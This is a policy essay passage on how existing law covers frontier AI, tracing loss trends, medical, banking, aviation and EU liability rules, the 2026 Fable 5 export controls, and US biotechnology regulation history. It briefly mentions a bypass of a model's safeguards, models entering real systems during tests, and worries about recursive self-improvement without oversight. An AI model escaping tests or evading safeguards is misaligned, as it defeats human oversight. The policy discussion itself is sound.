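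*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the last one, *p*ₙ, belongs to the *N*th word. With natural logarithms, *e* raised to the power *L* is called the perplexity. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower loss.

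In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

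*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up, and it might flatten again. A few months of data from one company can't show which explanation is right.

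Loss also doesn't fully measure what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

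The two kinds of measure also give different results for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that proposes an explanation for why OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend while two broader indexes of capability don't. An earlier acceleration was more widespread, as Epoch AI found it in three of its four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

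Even if progress has accelerated, that doesn't show that frontier models differ in kind from older software. A falling loss means that models are getting better at the task they already do. Computer chips also improved quickly for decades, and nobody concluded from that alone that payroll programs needed a new body of law. The argument for a difference in kind has to rest on something else, such as how developers make the models or what the models do. Pachocki makes such an argument when he writes that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple training process that is hard to interpret, rather than from techniques designed for each ability.

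Models could be unsafe even if progress were slow. An ability can improve steadily for years without mattering much, then become good enough to complete a whole attack.

Faster progress gives governments less time to respond. If models improve seven times faster than they used to, a rule that takes three years to pass may address a problem that has already changed. This favours rules that officials can amend quickly and information that reaches them early, under either an existing statute or a new one.

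Some AI researchers also worry about where the pace of AI development could lead. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people no longer control the process. This would be a new hazard, because earlier software such as payroll programs and loan-scoring systems could not design its successors. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each stop at a limit until it understands and can monitor its models well enough to continue. But a limit on loss alone would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems.

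## How far existing rules for software and machine learning reach

Regulators in several industries already check software before anyone relies on it. They nearly always start from the software's intended purpose, so it is unclear how much of this checking still happens for a frontier model with no specific purpose.

### Medical devices and intended use

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on how its maker intends it to be used. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as a product intended, among other things, to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Officials infer that intention mainly from labels, advertisements and other claims. A program sold for spotting lung tumours is therefore a device, even if it shares most of its code with a program sold for sharpening photographs, which isn't one.

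The manufacturer has to give the FDA evidence about the use it claims. For a moderate-risk device, this usually means comparing it with one already on sale, and for the riskiest devices it normally means clinical trials. The maker of a tumour detector, for example, would run it on scans with known diagnoses, then report how many tumours it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

Developers of machine-learning medical devices like to retrain their systems, but a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks the changes could bring. Suppose an approved detector finds 92 percent of tumours. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more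 hospitals, provided each new version still finds at least 92 percent on a fixed set of test scans without raising more false alarms. A version that also looked for broken ribs would need a new application, because the plan covered only tumours.

This supports the case for existing law, since a small amendment was enough to fit machine learning into a much older statute. But the plan works only if the manufacturer knows what will change. A company that builds its product on someone else's frontier model may not know what the developer altered in the latest update, and can keep using the old version only as long as the developer offers it.

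The developer itself is generally outside these rules if it makes no medical claims for its model. Even if many people ask the model about their symptoms, the FDA has no stated use to examine.

### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

American banks have had federal guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, since 2011. It treated a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The bank was responsible for checking the model, even if it had bought it from somebody else. Its staff had to examine whether the method made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted 40 defaults among 1,000 loans and 70 borrowers defaulted, the bank was supposed to find out why. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", or criticism from people who understood the model and had enough independence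 and influence to get it changed.

Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains that the new guidance keeps validation and monitoring but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is unenforceable, and examiners won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

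Federal guidance on how to check models covers a bank that scores loans with an ordinary statistical model, but not one that uses a frontier model for the same job. Defenders of existing law expect regulators to apply the same rules to a given use whatever the technology, but here the regulators excluded the newer technology.

The agencies may have had a good reason, since methods designed for numerical estimates could give false comfort about a model that writes paragraphs. They said they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers have to work out many of the answers themselves in the meantime. The article also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, which is less alarming than it looks because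 hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021.

### Why a trained model doesn't fit aviation rules

Aviation has some of the strictest software rules. To get FAA approval for an aircraft or its equipment, a company must show that the software is safe. Most companies do this by following DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the FAA accepts. The standard sorts software into five levels by the effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where it would not affect safety.

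Engineers then trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also trace in the other direction, so that any line of code without a requirement stands out. Suppose the software must sound a warning when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At level A the engineers must show that each of those two conditions can change the result by itself, which takes three tests:

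| Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in height, and the first and third differ only in gear position. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests of this kind, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The method fails for neural networks, the kind of system behind frontier models. The code that runs a network is fairly short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so a few tests could exercise nearly every line. But the network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can say which requirement a particular number serves. An engineer could therefore test every line of code and still know very little about how the network would behave in a storm.

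The FAA acknowledged the problem in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. Until regulators accept some other form of evidence, the strict rules mostly keep such networks out of critical flight software. A model with no assigned function can't begin the process, because its level depends on what happens when its function fails. This protects passengers effectively, but it depends on the FAA's control over what goes into an aircraft, and no agency has similar control over the software used in offices.

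### Software as a product in European liability law

Product liability law requires no approval and applies after someone is hurt. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive makes explicit that software is a product, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that it treats AI developers as manufacturers.

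Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help people injured by AI, since few of them could explain how a model arrived at its answer.

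The directive also addresses some of the problems fine-tuning causes. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original developer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The original developer remains liable for defects within its control, including those it introduces in an update.

A developer can't escape the directive by declining to name an intended use, because courts have to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. Courts must still decide how much safety the public may expect from a model that can both write poems and debug power-station software. A developer can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict that defence. The defence may be important for frontier models because even experts struggle to test their abilities.

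The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They can't claim if a model unfairly refuses them a loan, and companies can't claim at all. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

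The United States has no comparable federal statute. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that liability is emerging through lawsuits, including one in which Florida accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product.

| Rules | Trigger | Who has the duty | Evidence required | Effect of having no intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A medical use that the maker intends | The device manufacturer | Test results for that use, usually before sale | The model itself stays outside the rules |
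| US bank guidance | A bank's use of a quantitative model | The bank | Validation and monitoring, but not enforceable | Generative AI is outside the guidance even when a bank gives it a defined task |
| Aviation software | Software in an aircraft or equipment that needs approval | The company seeking approval | Traces from requirements to code and tests | The FAA has no function to assess |
| EU product liability | Harm from a defective product | The manufacturer, including a software developer | None before release; the victim must make a case afterwards | Courts consider foreseeable uses |

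### One model in a clinic, a bank and an intruder's hands

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in the United States, and a clinic, a bank and a criminal all start using it.

The same AI model could read the same chest scan with or without an FDA review, depending on how it was marketed. If a clinic buys a tool from a startup that uses the model to read chest scans and write summaries, the startup is a device manufacturer and must meet the FDA's requirements. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, but it kept software that analyses medical images under the FDA's authority. A tool that only shortened a radiologist's written report might qualify for the exemption. If a doctor at the clinic instead pasted a scan into the model developer's ordinary chatbot, nobody would have sold a device for that purpose, and the doctor would answer for any mistake under malpractice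 law.

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to score loan applications. The model-risk guidance doesn't apply, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids discrimination and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. The bank can ask the model why it gave a low score, but the model's answer may be plausible without being the actual reason. If the bank can't establish the real reasons, it shouldn't use the model for this. These duties fall on the bank, and the developer may never learn that its model is being used to score loan applicants.

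If a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a company's network, the break-in is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Arkoudas compares this to how governments treat knives, allowing people to make them but punishing those who kill with them. But no federal agency has a duty to find out, before a model is released, how much it would help an intruder. The major state laws would require the developer to publish how it assesses such risks, but would not require it to pass a test.

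Wang and colleagues observe that sector rules already cover many uses of general-purpose models, and the examples of the clinic and the bank mostly support this. But the intruder doesn't belong to a sector, and no one checks the model's underlying abilities, which all three users rely on. An FDA reviewer would look at how well the startup's tool reads scans, and would have no reason to ask whether the model underneath could take over the hospital's network.

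### The export controls of June 2026

The Trump administration responded to this gap by using a law written for other purposes. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. The Commerce Department found a possible way around those safeguards and sent the company a directive on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone.

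The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass helped Fable 5 find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could find them without a bypass. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls. An outsider can't tell from these accounts how serious the problem was.

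On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed. The word "approve" is striking because the administration had just disclaimed any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is among those who call the result de facto licensing.

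Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption tools and some defence software for decades. Graylin and Rosenwasser count the Fable 5 order as the first time it applied such controls to an AI model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered even people who only used the model. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not a copy of the model, and it is hard to say whether that counts as exporting a sensitive technology under a law whose drafters had transfers in mind.

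No court ruled on the question in Anthropic's case, because the company negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find cooperation faster and more favourable than litigation. That is probably sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, the limits of the power will stay unclear. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did file a lawsuit.

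### Governing by presidential pressure

Law professors Meyer and Sitaraman had described this way of governing before the June episode. *Presidential Regulation* (2025) uses that term for presidents' use of their own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress didn't explicitly contemplate. They consider the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. When an agency writes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who objects. A president who acts alone "decides which outside interest groups to consult", according to a passage Richard Murphy quotes in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

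The Commerce Department issued the June order under an export statute, so the president was not acting entirely alone. Ramzanali and Lenhart still apply the criticism to the order, and most of it fits. The letter gave Anthropic few reasons, the terms for lifting the controls were unclear, and the policy changed twice in 18 days. The request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 release to approved customers had even less formal basis. Courts offer limited protection because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the usual procedures for making and challenging rules.

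Ramzanali and Lenhart also see a longer-term problem, which they call "regulatory debt". Programmers speak of technical debt when they patch a program in a hurry and make every later change harder. They argue that a government does something similar when it keeps using laws that Congress wrote for other industries. Axios describes export controls, voluntary testing and procurement rules as the building blocks of the administration's "shadow AI policy". Procurement can be a powerful tool. Chatham House reports that a directive on 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

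The argument for acting this way is that it is fast. Writing an ordinary rule often takes more than a year, and criminals could copy a working jailbreak in an afternoon. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the June controls but accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile group real advantages if the model's safeguards failed. Congress had given nobody a power designed for that situation, so an official who believed the danger was serious had to use an ill-fitting law or do nothing.

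A statute can let a regulator act quickly and still limit its power. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, it can order airlines to act before the public has had a chance to comment, but it has to identify the condition. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to issue emergency orders, and require each order to include written reasons and an expiry date. The regulator could keep details of a jailbreak secret while telling the company what it had to fix. Most of what Meyer and Sitaraman object to comes from the lack of such limits.

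The order's terms also did damage that its speed doesn't excuse. A ban on foreign nationals shut out researchers and security specialists in allied countries, and would have kept many of Anthropic's own engineers from working on their product. Chatham House notes that the European Union lost access to Mythos 5 only days after Anthropic offered it. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warn that unexplained controls will make companies slow the release of new models. Chatham House points out that stopping a model just before release doesn't slow the research behind it, though people who want slower frontier development might welcome the delay.

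Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that the order pushed customers towards Chinese models. They note that China's Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day with a promise of borderless access. A company can't train a model overnight, so the timing is better evidence of Z.ai's marketing than of the order's effects. They are more convincing on the broader point that a foreign hospital that has lost access to an American model in one evening has good reason to keep a downloadable one in reserve.

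Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper with Wang, drew a different lesson from the episode. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, he again favours rules for each sector and also wants independent testing, because he considers the companies' own blog posts about their tests insufficient.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a more conventional example of an old power. Its governing statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in almost every kind of business, so the prohibition doesn't depend on what a model is for. A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

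In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The investigation is separate from an earlier FTC inquiry into AI and minors.

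Without waiting for Congress, the FTC can subpoena the kind of evidence that Casper and colleagues want from disclosure laws. It can then compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers knew. But its power to police deception works best against companies that make claims. The agency would have much more to contradict if a developer had published a detailed safety framework than if it had promised little about safety, which is one reason to require every large developer to publish one.

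The FTC also acts late and often can't impose a fine for a first offence. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. It can investigate incidents like those of 2026, in which models entered real systems during tests, but it doesn't approve testing arrangements beforehand.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has deliberately relied on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them using the powers they already had. It did not propose an AI statute or a new regulator.

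In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator would oversee the startup's scan reader, and financial regulators would oversee the bank's loan model. The Bank of England's rules on model risk, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, cover models with qualitative as well as numerical output. Producing text therefore doesn't exclude a frontier model from the rules, so British regulators have avoided the gap that their American counterparts created in April. The intruder would face prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The only official check on a frontier model before its release would be voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute.

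In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the government has put international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that these international principles should come before a British bill. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

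That order makes some sense because Britain depends heavily on American models, and the June episode showed how quickly Washington can withdraw them. The largest developers might also delay releasing models in Britain if they disliked its law. But international principles don't bind developers until a government turns them into law, and negotiating them could take years. Illinois, with about a fifth of Britain's population, has already enacted requirements for incident reporting and independent audits on its own.

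## Why the United States wrote no new law for genetically modified crops

Britain's reliance on existing regulators has an American precedent. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that the statutes on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to govern the products of genetic engineering, and Congress has never passed a general law on the safety of biotechnology. People who want existing law applied to AI can point to forty years of experience with this approach, but its results have been mixed, and it depended on powers that no agency has over general software.

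### From laboratory guidelines to a national policy

In the 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that their own experiments might create dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, responded in 1976 with guidelines for containing such experiments. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) explains that these guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills for a unified biotechnology law over the next few years and passed none.

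Laboratory containment no longer worked once researchers wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. Scientists at the University of California had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, and planned to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the field test because the NIH hadn't properly assessed its environmental effects. That spring the administration formed a working group to decide whether the laws on traditionally bred products were adequate for engineered ones.

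The group decided that existing laws were mostly adequate. It published a proposal in December 1984, and the final policy followed in June 1986 as the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The group reasoned that existing laws could protect the public sooner than a new statute and would give companies more certainty. It also saw no obvious way to write a single statute, because genetic engineering could produce foods, medicines, pesticides and bacteria for treating sewage, and different agencies were responsible for each. Opponents of a single AI law now make a similar argument about general-purpose models.

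Officials also wanted to avoid holding back "an infant industry". When the White House (1986) announced the policy, it predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force. But the framework allows for later legislation by Congress if experience shows a need for it.

The 1984 proposal included a science board with power to supervise the agencies' reviews. Hoffmann (1989), in a law-review history of the policy, describes the committee that replaced it as only advisory. This left no easy way to settle disputes between agencies over which should review a product.

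Opponents challenged the framework's legality in federal court before Judge Gesell, but the framework survived. A more lasting objection came from Fogleman (1987), who argued in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed the older laws for finished products, not research. An outdoor experiment has no customers and no label, so a law about sales may not cover it. Such a law may also not cover an AI model that a developer uses only inside the company.

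### Three premises and the evidence for them

Lawyers often reduce the framework to three premises:

- Agencies should regulate a product according to what it is and how people use it, whatever technique produced it.
- They should restrict it only if it poses a risk that scientists can verify.
- Modified products are continuous with familiar ones, so agencies can judge them under the same laws.

Suppose two kinds of wheat resist the same fungus. A breeder made one by crossing wheat with a wild relative, and an engineer made the other by inserting the resistance gene from that relative. Under the framework's premises, an agency should treat them alike and use its experience with the crossbred wheat to decide what to look for in the engineered wheat. Public unease about the technique would not be enough reason to restrict it.

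The argument depends most on engineered crops posing the same kinds of risk as conventionally bred ones, since older laws might miss a danger that no plant breeder had ever seen. In 1986 hardly anyone had grown an engineered plant outdoors. The evidence consisted of a decade of laboratory work, during which the NIH had gradually relaxed its guidelines, and a much longer history of breeding crops and releasing farm microbes.

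The best-known scientific support for the decision came afterward, in 1987, when a National Academy of Sciences committee published *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms into the Environment*. The committee found no evidence that the technique itself, or moving genes between unrelated species, created unique hazards, and it concluded that the risks were the same in kind as those of other organisms. Those risks can still be serious. Kudzu, an ordinary vine that people introduced from Asia, has smothered large areas of the American South. The committee wanted reviewers to consider the organism and where it would be released.

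Two years later the National Research Council turned this advice into a procedure in *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms*. A reviewer would first ask whether scientists were familiar with the plant or microbe, its new trait and the environment. If they had safely grown something similar in similar conditions, the trial could go ahead with ordinary precautions. If not, the reviewer would ask how well researchers could confine the organism and what it might do if it escaped. Corn is fairly easy to confine because it rarely survives without farmers, whereas nobody can collect a soil bacterium once it has spread.

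In 1992 the government confirmed that genetic modification alone should not trigger oversight. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, a 2016 draft, quotes the 1992 policy as allowing oversight only "where the risk posed by the introduction is unreasonable". Officials can't apply that standard without information about the risk. For crops, much of it came from field trials, which usually needed a permit, so the agencies could learn about a plant before they had to decide whether it was dangerous.

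### How three agencies divided the work

The framework assigned most products to the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA, according to their use. Sometimes this required interpreting an old law broadly. The EPA, for example, read "chemicals" in the Toxic Substances Control Act to include some living microbes.

| Agency | Older law | What the agency reviews | Main check before sale |
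|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | Plant-pest and quarantine laws | Organisms that might harm plants | A permit for field trials, then a decision to stop regulating the plant |
| EPA | Pesticide law | Pesticides, including those that a plant makes itself | Registration |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | New chemicals, including some engineered microbes | Notice to the agency before manufacture |
| FDA | Food and drug law | The safety of food | Approval for new additives, and voluntary consultation on most engineered crops |

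Corn that produces its own insecticide goes to all three agencies. The USDA considers whether the plant could harm other plants, the EPA examines the insecticide, and the FDA considers the rest of the food.

According to the framework, companies would have to demonstrate the safety of each agricultural or industrial product to an agency before selling it. The FDA's 1992 policy on foods from new plant varieties is hard to reconcile with that promise. American law requires approval for a substance added to food unless experts generally recognize it as safe. The FDA presumed that the added DNA was safe, since people eat DNA in nearly every meal, and that most of the resulting proteins would be safe too if they resembled those already in food. The developer would compare the new variety with its ordinary counterpart for extra toxins, missing nutrients and new allergens, much as in the test food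 regulators call substantial equivalence. The developer needed approval only if an added substance differed significantly from familiar ones. Otherwise, the FDA encouraged but did not require developers to consult it.

Some FDA staff disagreed. Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, wrote in an internal memo that the agency's technical experts thought engineering and traditional breeding led to different risks. A federal court nevertheless upheld the policy in 2000. The next year the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it before selling an engineered food, but it never finalized the rule.

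Nearly every engineered crop has gone through the consultation anyway. Developers told staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, that it had become a de facto requirement (*The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, staff papers, January 2026). American AI developers are now in a similar position with the White House's voluntary tests, except that the White House, unlike the FDA, has not published what it looks for.

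### A plant-pest law that followed the technique

The plant-pest law gave USDA power over things that damage plants, such as insects and fungi. Most engineered crops don't damage plants, so to bring them under the law, the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote rules in 1987 that mainly covered engineered organisms if a plant pest had supplied some of their DNA or had helped to insert it.

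The rules on plant pests covered most of the early crops because of a common laboratory method. The bacterium *Agrobacterium* causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Engineers remove the tumour-causing genes, add the gene they want, and use the bacterium to deliver it. The finished plant can't give other plants tumours, but it fell under the rules because it was made using a pest. A developer could instead use a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated particles into plant cells. If none of the DNA came from a pest, the same trait in the same species could fall outside the rules. The National Academies cite a grass made with a gene gun as an example of how the cost of review encourages developers to design products that the rules don't cover.

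So an agency committed to regulating products ended up with a trigger based largely on process. The inconsistency dates from the framework's 1986 text, which defined USDA's "regulated articles" as engineered organisms containing genetic material from a plant pest. The definition probably took this form because the department needed some connection to the law it was using. The staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology nonetheless describe such triggers as a deviation from the framework's original premise.

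The old law also excluded harms that mattered to farmers. Some alfalfa growers feared that bees would carry pollen from a herbicide-tolerant variety into their fields, in which case they could lose customers who wanted unmodified alfalfa. In 2013 a federal appeals court agreed with APHIS that this kind of harm was not plant-pest damage. Once the agency had concluded that the variety wasn't a pest, it had no power to keep regulating the crop.

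APHIS tried to fix the trigger for regulation in 2020. *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes the change as the first comprehensive revision since 1987, focused on an organism's properties instead of how it was produced. The rule exempted some plants that breeders could have developed conventionally. For example, a natural mutation can switch off a single gene, just as gene editing can.

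In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the new rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (National Law Review, 2026). That statute governs how agencies make and justify their rules, and according to the commission's staff, the court faulted APHIS partly for not adequately considering its own rulemaking record. The decision therefore doesn't show that a product-based trigger is unlawful, though it does show how fragile a reform can be when an agency makes it by reinterpreting an old statute.

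Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) explains that the restored rules again depend largely on whether a developer used a plant pest. APHIS still decides case by case. In August 2026 it stopped regulating an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). In October it did the same for a marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*). A system based on risk would probably have treated the two plants very differently, because scientists hope to return the chestnut to wild forests, while the marigold is a garden flower.

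APHIS is trying again to change its biotechnology rules. In May 2026 it asked for public comment on questions including whether its general plant-pest regulations could replace those rules altogether, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. On 8 June it sent the White House a narrower interim rule. According to an official description quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), the rule would exempt products that USDA had already reviewed and deregulated, and plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates. APHIS had apparently not published the interim rule by early December.

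### A salmon and a mosquito under drug law

No older statute clearly fit engineered animals, so the FDA used its authority over animal drugs. The law defines a drug broadly enough to include something intended to change how an animal's body works. The FDA reasoned that DNA inserted into a fish to make it grow faster met this definition, so it treated the DNA as the drug.

AquaBounty had put a growth-hormone gene from Chinook salmon into Atlantic salmon, along with DNA from an eel-like fish to keep the gene active all year. The modified salmon reached market size in roughly half the usual time. Under the drug law, the FDA had to ask whether the inserted DNA was safe for the fish, whether the fish was safe to eat, and whether the DNA worked as the company claimed. These are sensible questions, but the public was at least as worried about what would happen if the fish escaped and bred with wild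 salmon.

The FDA dealt with that worry mainly through a separate law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It approved the salmon in 2015, about twenty years after AquaBounty first approached the agency, on the condition that the company raise sterile females in tanks on land. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not adequately studied the consequences of an escape, but left the approval in place. AquaBounty began selling the fish in the United States in 2021 and stopped farming them in 2024, when it ran short of money. Besides the regulatory delay, the company had faced refusals from many retailers to stock the fish.

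The engineered mosquito fit animal drug law even less well. The company Oxitec altered male mosquitoes so that their female offspring would die before they could bite anyone, which shrinks the population over several generations. Treating the altered DNA as an animal drug meant applying a law on the safety and effectiveness of animal medicines, even though the DNA was intended to kill the mosquito's female offspring.

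Oxitec applied to USDA in 2010 for field trials of its genetically modified mosquito. The application moved in 2011 to the FDA, which worked on an environmental assessment until 2016. The FDA then decided that the mosquito was a pesticide because it was intended to reduce the mosquito population, which made it the EPA's responsibility. The EPA oversaw field trials from 2021 to 2024, and the mosquito still lacked full American approval in January 2026. Approval in Brazil took nine years, from 2011 to 2020. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's staff blame the American delay on the transfers between agencies. The transfers explain much of the delay, but Oxitec also replaced its first strain with a newer one and had to redo some of the work.

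The staff compare the mosquito with a virus-resistant papaya that, by their account, three agencies reviewed in "just two years". Their own timeline shows six years from the papaya's first application for field trials to full approval, which is the right figure to compare with the mosquito's fifteen, though the gap is still large. The papaya fitted the existing categories because it was a plant, a food and a product with a trait that acted against a pest.

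### How defenders and critics read the record

The government last revised the framework in January 2017. The update listed which agency handled which kind of product, which could make the system easier to follow, but it gave no agency new powers and did not make the drug law better suited to regulating fish.

Defenders of the framework can point out that more than 90 percent of American corn, cotton, canola, soybeans and sugar beet now comes from engineered varieties. In 2016 a large review by the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, which supports the continuity premise for food.

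However, the good record isn't evidence that checks were unnecessary. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil-nut protein into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Tests showed that people with nut allergies would probably react to the soybeans, and Pioneer dropped the product before selling any. Developers knew that the FDA would expect an answer about allergens, whether or not it formally required one.

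Consumer and environmental groups object that the FDA makes most consultation voluntary for developers, and that USDA can't act on harms outside its plant-pest powers. Many developers, on the other hand, complain that reviews are slow for products with familiar traits. Both complaints can be right, because a rule that triggers review based on the laboratory tool used to make a plant can cover a harmless marigold and miss a grass that deserves attention.

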